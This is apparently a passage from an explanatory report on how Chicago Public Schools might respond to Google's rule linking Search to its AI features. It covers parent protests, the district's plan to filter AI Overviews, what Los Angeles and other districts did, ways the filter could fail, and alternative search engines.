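Illinois Families for Public Schools organized a protest for Wednesday 11 November. According to Action Network, supporters were to gather in Mary Bartelme Park at 3 p.m. and hold a press conference outside Google's West Loop office at 4 p.m. The protest was part of a national campaign. Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11* invited parents to rally at Google offices around the country, and *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported protests in six cities.

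About 30 people, including parents, educators and students, attended the Chicago protest, according to TechSpot. They chanted, "Hey Google, nice try. We don't want your Gemini." The crowd was small for a district with more than 300,000 students, but Seminera's photograph shows that it included school board members, who can vote on the protesters' demands.

The protesters wanted Google to let schools use Search without AI. Cassie Creswell, who leads the parent group, told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" for a for-profit company to dictate how technology operates in schools. Kimberly Tobin, the Burroughs Elementary parent, told Focal News that Google's move felt "like an ultimatum".

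Illinois Families for Public Schools and the local chapter of Schools Beyond Screens wanted the district to adopt a three-year moratorium on AI, a clear and consistent policy, and limits on screen time in every grade. Google could not have met these demands. Even if it had offered an AI-free Search, CPS would still have had guidance for teachers instead of a binding policy.

Focal News reported that Google's reply described Guided Learning but didn't address the protest or answer questions about cutting off Search. Eng asked why Google wouldn't offer schools a search engine without AI, and the company referred her to a blog post that doesn't answer the question.

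Some Google employees agreed with the protesters. More than 550 signed a petition for schools to have Search without AI, according to Carrillo and Schmitz. They wanted schools to be able to turn off the AI "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole", the Associated Press reported. They also worried about the company's image, writing that the press coverage made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI". The petition suggests that many people inside Google consider the request reasonable. It is weaker evidence that the change is technically easy, because the signers are not known to work on Search.

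### The committee meeting on 3 December

The district gave its first concrete answer at a meeting of the board's Student Success Committee on 3 December. Karen Zaccor, the member who is drafting a resolution on AI, asked for an update. Chief information officer Ed Wagner replied, according to Kelleher, that his office would update its filters that night, test them over the next week and then use them across the district to block the AI summaries in Google Search. On that schedule, the filters would reach all schools no earlier than about 10 December, perhaps only a few weeks before Google's rule takes effect.

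Wagner also said that his office had begun exploring other search engines. "We're already having some conversations with some of the folks out there," he told the committee, without naming any companies. It was sensible to start before the district knew whether the filter worked, because it would have little time to find a replacement if the filter failed in January.

District staff are developing a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, the association of big-city districts, and will bring it to the board. Nobody announced a moratorium. A shared policy could help Chicago in its dispute with Google, because Google would find it harder to ignore many large districts asking for the same setting. There is no report that the council is negotiating with Google.

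The committee also heard from Jennifer Toure, a parent at Nettlehorst, whose preschool and primary-grade children had mentioned watching television or doing an online lesson at school. She asked how CPS would become "more intentional" about screen time, educational apps and AI in the classroom. Macquline King, the superintendent, promised to work with the district's "labor partners", chiefly the Chicago Teachers Union, on telling parents how much screen time their children get. This will probably take longer than the filter, because Wagner's office can update software overnight, while somebody in each classroom may have to keep track of screen time.

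### How a filter removes the summary

A browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser, can remove an AI Overview and leave the links, which an address filter can't do. Google sends the results page as code, with the summary and the links in separate blocks. A school can install an extension on every student's Chromebook. When the page loads, the extension finds the block that holds the summary and hides or deletes it.

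A student who searched for the question about mitochondria in muscle cells would see a page that starts with the links. The student could still find the answer, but would have to choose a site and find the relevant paragraph.

A filter could also add "-ai" to every search a student types. That would be simpler, but it would work only as long as Google allows it. The undated online petition *stop google ai overview on school devices*, apparently by a student, says that "-ai" and several other tricks have stopped working. Eng's November report that "-ai" works is better evidence, but the trick may not work for every account or may not last.

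CPS hasn't said which method it will use or whether it is buying a product. The choice affects privacy because, if an extension only hides the summary, Google still receives the student's question and may still run it through its AI. Hiding the summary removes the temptation to copy the answer, but it wouldn't address the concerns of parents who object to Google's AI processing children's questions.

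### What Los Angeles did first

Los Angeles had already removed the summaries when Wagner spoke. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parent group, addressed the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November. By Monday the summaries had disappeared from Google searches on school-issued devices, the Associated Press reported.

The district removed AI Overview from students' search results without announcing it. It confirmed the change after parents sent the group videos of their children's laptop screens, which showed search results without the summaries. In a statement, the district said it had "temporarily suspended" the feature to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". It didn't tell the group how it had done this or how long the suspension would last.

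The district probably used another company's software, as Merod also reported. The district mentioned "third-party tools" among the safeguards it keeps under review, and the Associated Press considered such a tool the likely explanation. Neither report names the product.

The speed of the change is encouraging for Chicago because it suggests that a large district can remove the summaries without a long engineering project. The parents' videos are good evidence that the filter worked on the devices they filmed, but the videos don't show how often it misses a summary or whether it will keep working after Google's next redesign.

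Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins that remove the summaries, according to the Associated Press. Focal News' *SFUSD Blocks Google AI Search Features on Student Chromebooks* (2026) reports that San Francisco has blocked both the summaries and Google's AI chatbot on district Chromebooks after more than 1,200 parents signed a petition. Software companies are competing to offer districts a workaround, according to Altavena, so CPS may be able to buy a filter if its own doesn't work.

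### How the filter could fail

The most likely problem is a change to Google's page. An extension has to recognize the summary by something in the code, such as a label or its place on the page. If Google renames or moves that part, even in an ordinary redesign, the extension may fail to hide the summary or may hide some of the links by mistake. A filter that depends on English wording could also miss a summary in Spanish.

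A week of testing in December can't catch faults that a redesign will cause in March, so someone in Wagner's office will have to keep checking. Students and teachers will often notice a failure first, so the district should give them an easy way to report it.

AI Mode has to be blocked separately from the summaries. Los Angeles disabled it on student devices at the start of the school year, more than two months before it removed the summaries. The online petition describes a school that blocked AI Mode while the summaries remained. Kelleher reports a promise to remove the summaries but nothing about AI Mode, so Wagner could make the opposite mistake and leave AI Mode available. Blocking it seems feasible. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive in the summer that many of her colleagues' schools had already stopped students from chatting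 with Google's search AI on school devices.

The filter will also miss devices that the district doesn't manage, such as students' phones. If the district attaches the extension to a student's account, it can also work in Chrome on a home computer, but the student can get around it by opening another browser. Los Angeles and San Francisco both describe their blocks as covering school devices. CPS hasn't said what its block will cover.

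An occasional failure matters more if the filter is meant to keep students safe than if it is meant to help them learn. A filter that removes 19 out of 20 summaries still helps with learning, because students will do most of their own reading. But the one summary that gets through could give a bad answer to a child in crisis.

### Will the filter still work under Google's rule?

The filter can work in 2027 only if CPS turns Search on, because otherwise students will see a message that Search is unavailable and there will be no results to filter. An administrator will have to enable Search, AI included, and then use the filter to hide the AI. The results page should have the same parts as it does now, so a filter that works in December should still work on the day the rule takes effect.

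It is less certain that Google will tolerate filtering. Chris Phillips, the Google vice president who announced the rule, said that schools that ban AI would not have Search, and a filter could count as a ban. But the rule seems to depend on what an administrator turns on in Google's settings, not on what other software does to the page. There is no report that Google has objected to the filter in Los Angeles or promised to allow it. Google could forbid filters in its terms or make the summaries harder to isolate. Either would attract more criticism from the members of Congress who already want an investigation, so Google has a good reason to leave the filters alone.

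CPS should also check whether "off" keeps students from seeing the AI, by trying a search from a student account on the first day. In July, Common Sense Media (2026) noted that schools could disable Search on Chromebooks, but that students could still reach it through the browser unless the school blocked google.com. If that remains possible, students could still see the AI in a district that has refused it. Phillips's description of the message suggests that Google intends to prevent this.

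### Other search engines

Changing the search engine is technically easy. Jack Kelanic, who runs technology for the Los Angeles schools, told a board committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." He drew applause when he said the district could stop using Google's products if the changes didn't suit its priorities.

The default search engine only handles searches typed into the browser's address bar, so CPS would also have to turn off or block Google Search to keep students from using it. Choosing a replacement will take more than one night. Ross advises districts to check each alternative's AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with their other systems.

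AI features could rule out some obvious alternatives to Google. Education Week reported that Microsoft keeps its Copilot chatbot off by default for school students, but they might still see AI features in the results of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that promotes itself on privacy, let users turn off its AI answers in 2025, but a school would need to lock that setting to keep students from turning them back on. It would also need a reliable replacement for SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results.

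Privacy requirements could delay the change more in Chicago than in Los Angeles. If a new search engine collects data that identifies students, Illinois law requires a written agreement with the company first. The district's own review of a generative AI product can also take up to 18 months. An engine that students use without signing in might raise fewer problems. These possible delays make Wagner's early conversations with other companies more important than the overnight switch.

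A new company could also do what Google did and add AI later. CPS would be better protected if its contract required an off switch for any new AI feature, or at least several months' notice. Google gave schools a few months' notice but no exact date.

In a comment quoted by Action Network, Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay argues that schools should treat the dispute as an opportunity to turn off the AI and teach students that "'Google' isn't a verb". Students would benefit from learning to use more than one search engine. But CPS would be changing a basic tool in the middle of the school year, and many teachers have probably written assignments and instructions around Google.

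### Comparing the four options

| Option | What students keep | What the district must do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Google's AI | Google Search, with AI Overviews and AI Mode or Guided Learning | Turn Search on, get parents' consent for students under 18, and explain the exception to its block | Students copy answers, or the AI responds badly to a child in crisis |
| Lose Search | Classroom, Docs and the rest of Google's package, and any website they can reach without Google Search | Nothing, since Search will be off by default | Research becomes harder, and students search on their phones instead |
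| Filter the AI | Google's links, without the summaries when the filter works | Turn Search on, run the filter, block AI Mode separately and keep testing both | A redesign breaks the filter, students use other devices, or Google objects |
| Change search engine | Another company's links, and the rest of Google's package | Choose and approve a product, make it the default, and leave Google Search off | Approval takes too long, results are worse, or the new engine adds AI too |

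Accepting the AI in Google Search would be the hardest option to reconcile with what CPS has told parents. The district blocks chatbots partly because it doubts their safeguards, and the AI in Search has the same weakness. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that the AI features reinforced signs of psychosis and mania and validated disordered eating. CPS might be able to defend accepting the AI, but only after Google had fixed these problems and Guided Learning had done well in its pilot.

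Going without Google Search or a replacement would be most consistent with the block and would cost the district nothing to set up. It would be hardest on students who have no other device at home, because their classmates could use Google on a phone or a family computer. Students would lose much less if they had another search engine, so CPS has no good reason to go without one for long.

The filter requires the least change from students and teachers, since they keep the search engine they know. It is a good choice for the coming months, but it leaves CPS dependent on a page that Google can change at any time. If the district wants to keep generative AI away from students for several years, another search engine with a contract that lets CPS turn AI off would be safer. Wagner's office can have the filter running before Google's rule takes effect and use the extra time to test replacements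 in a few schools.
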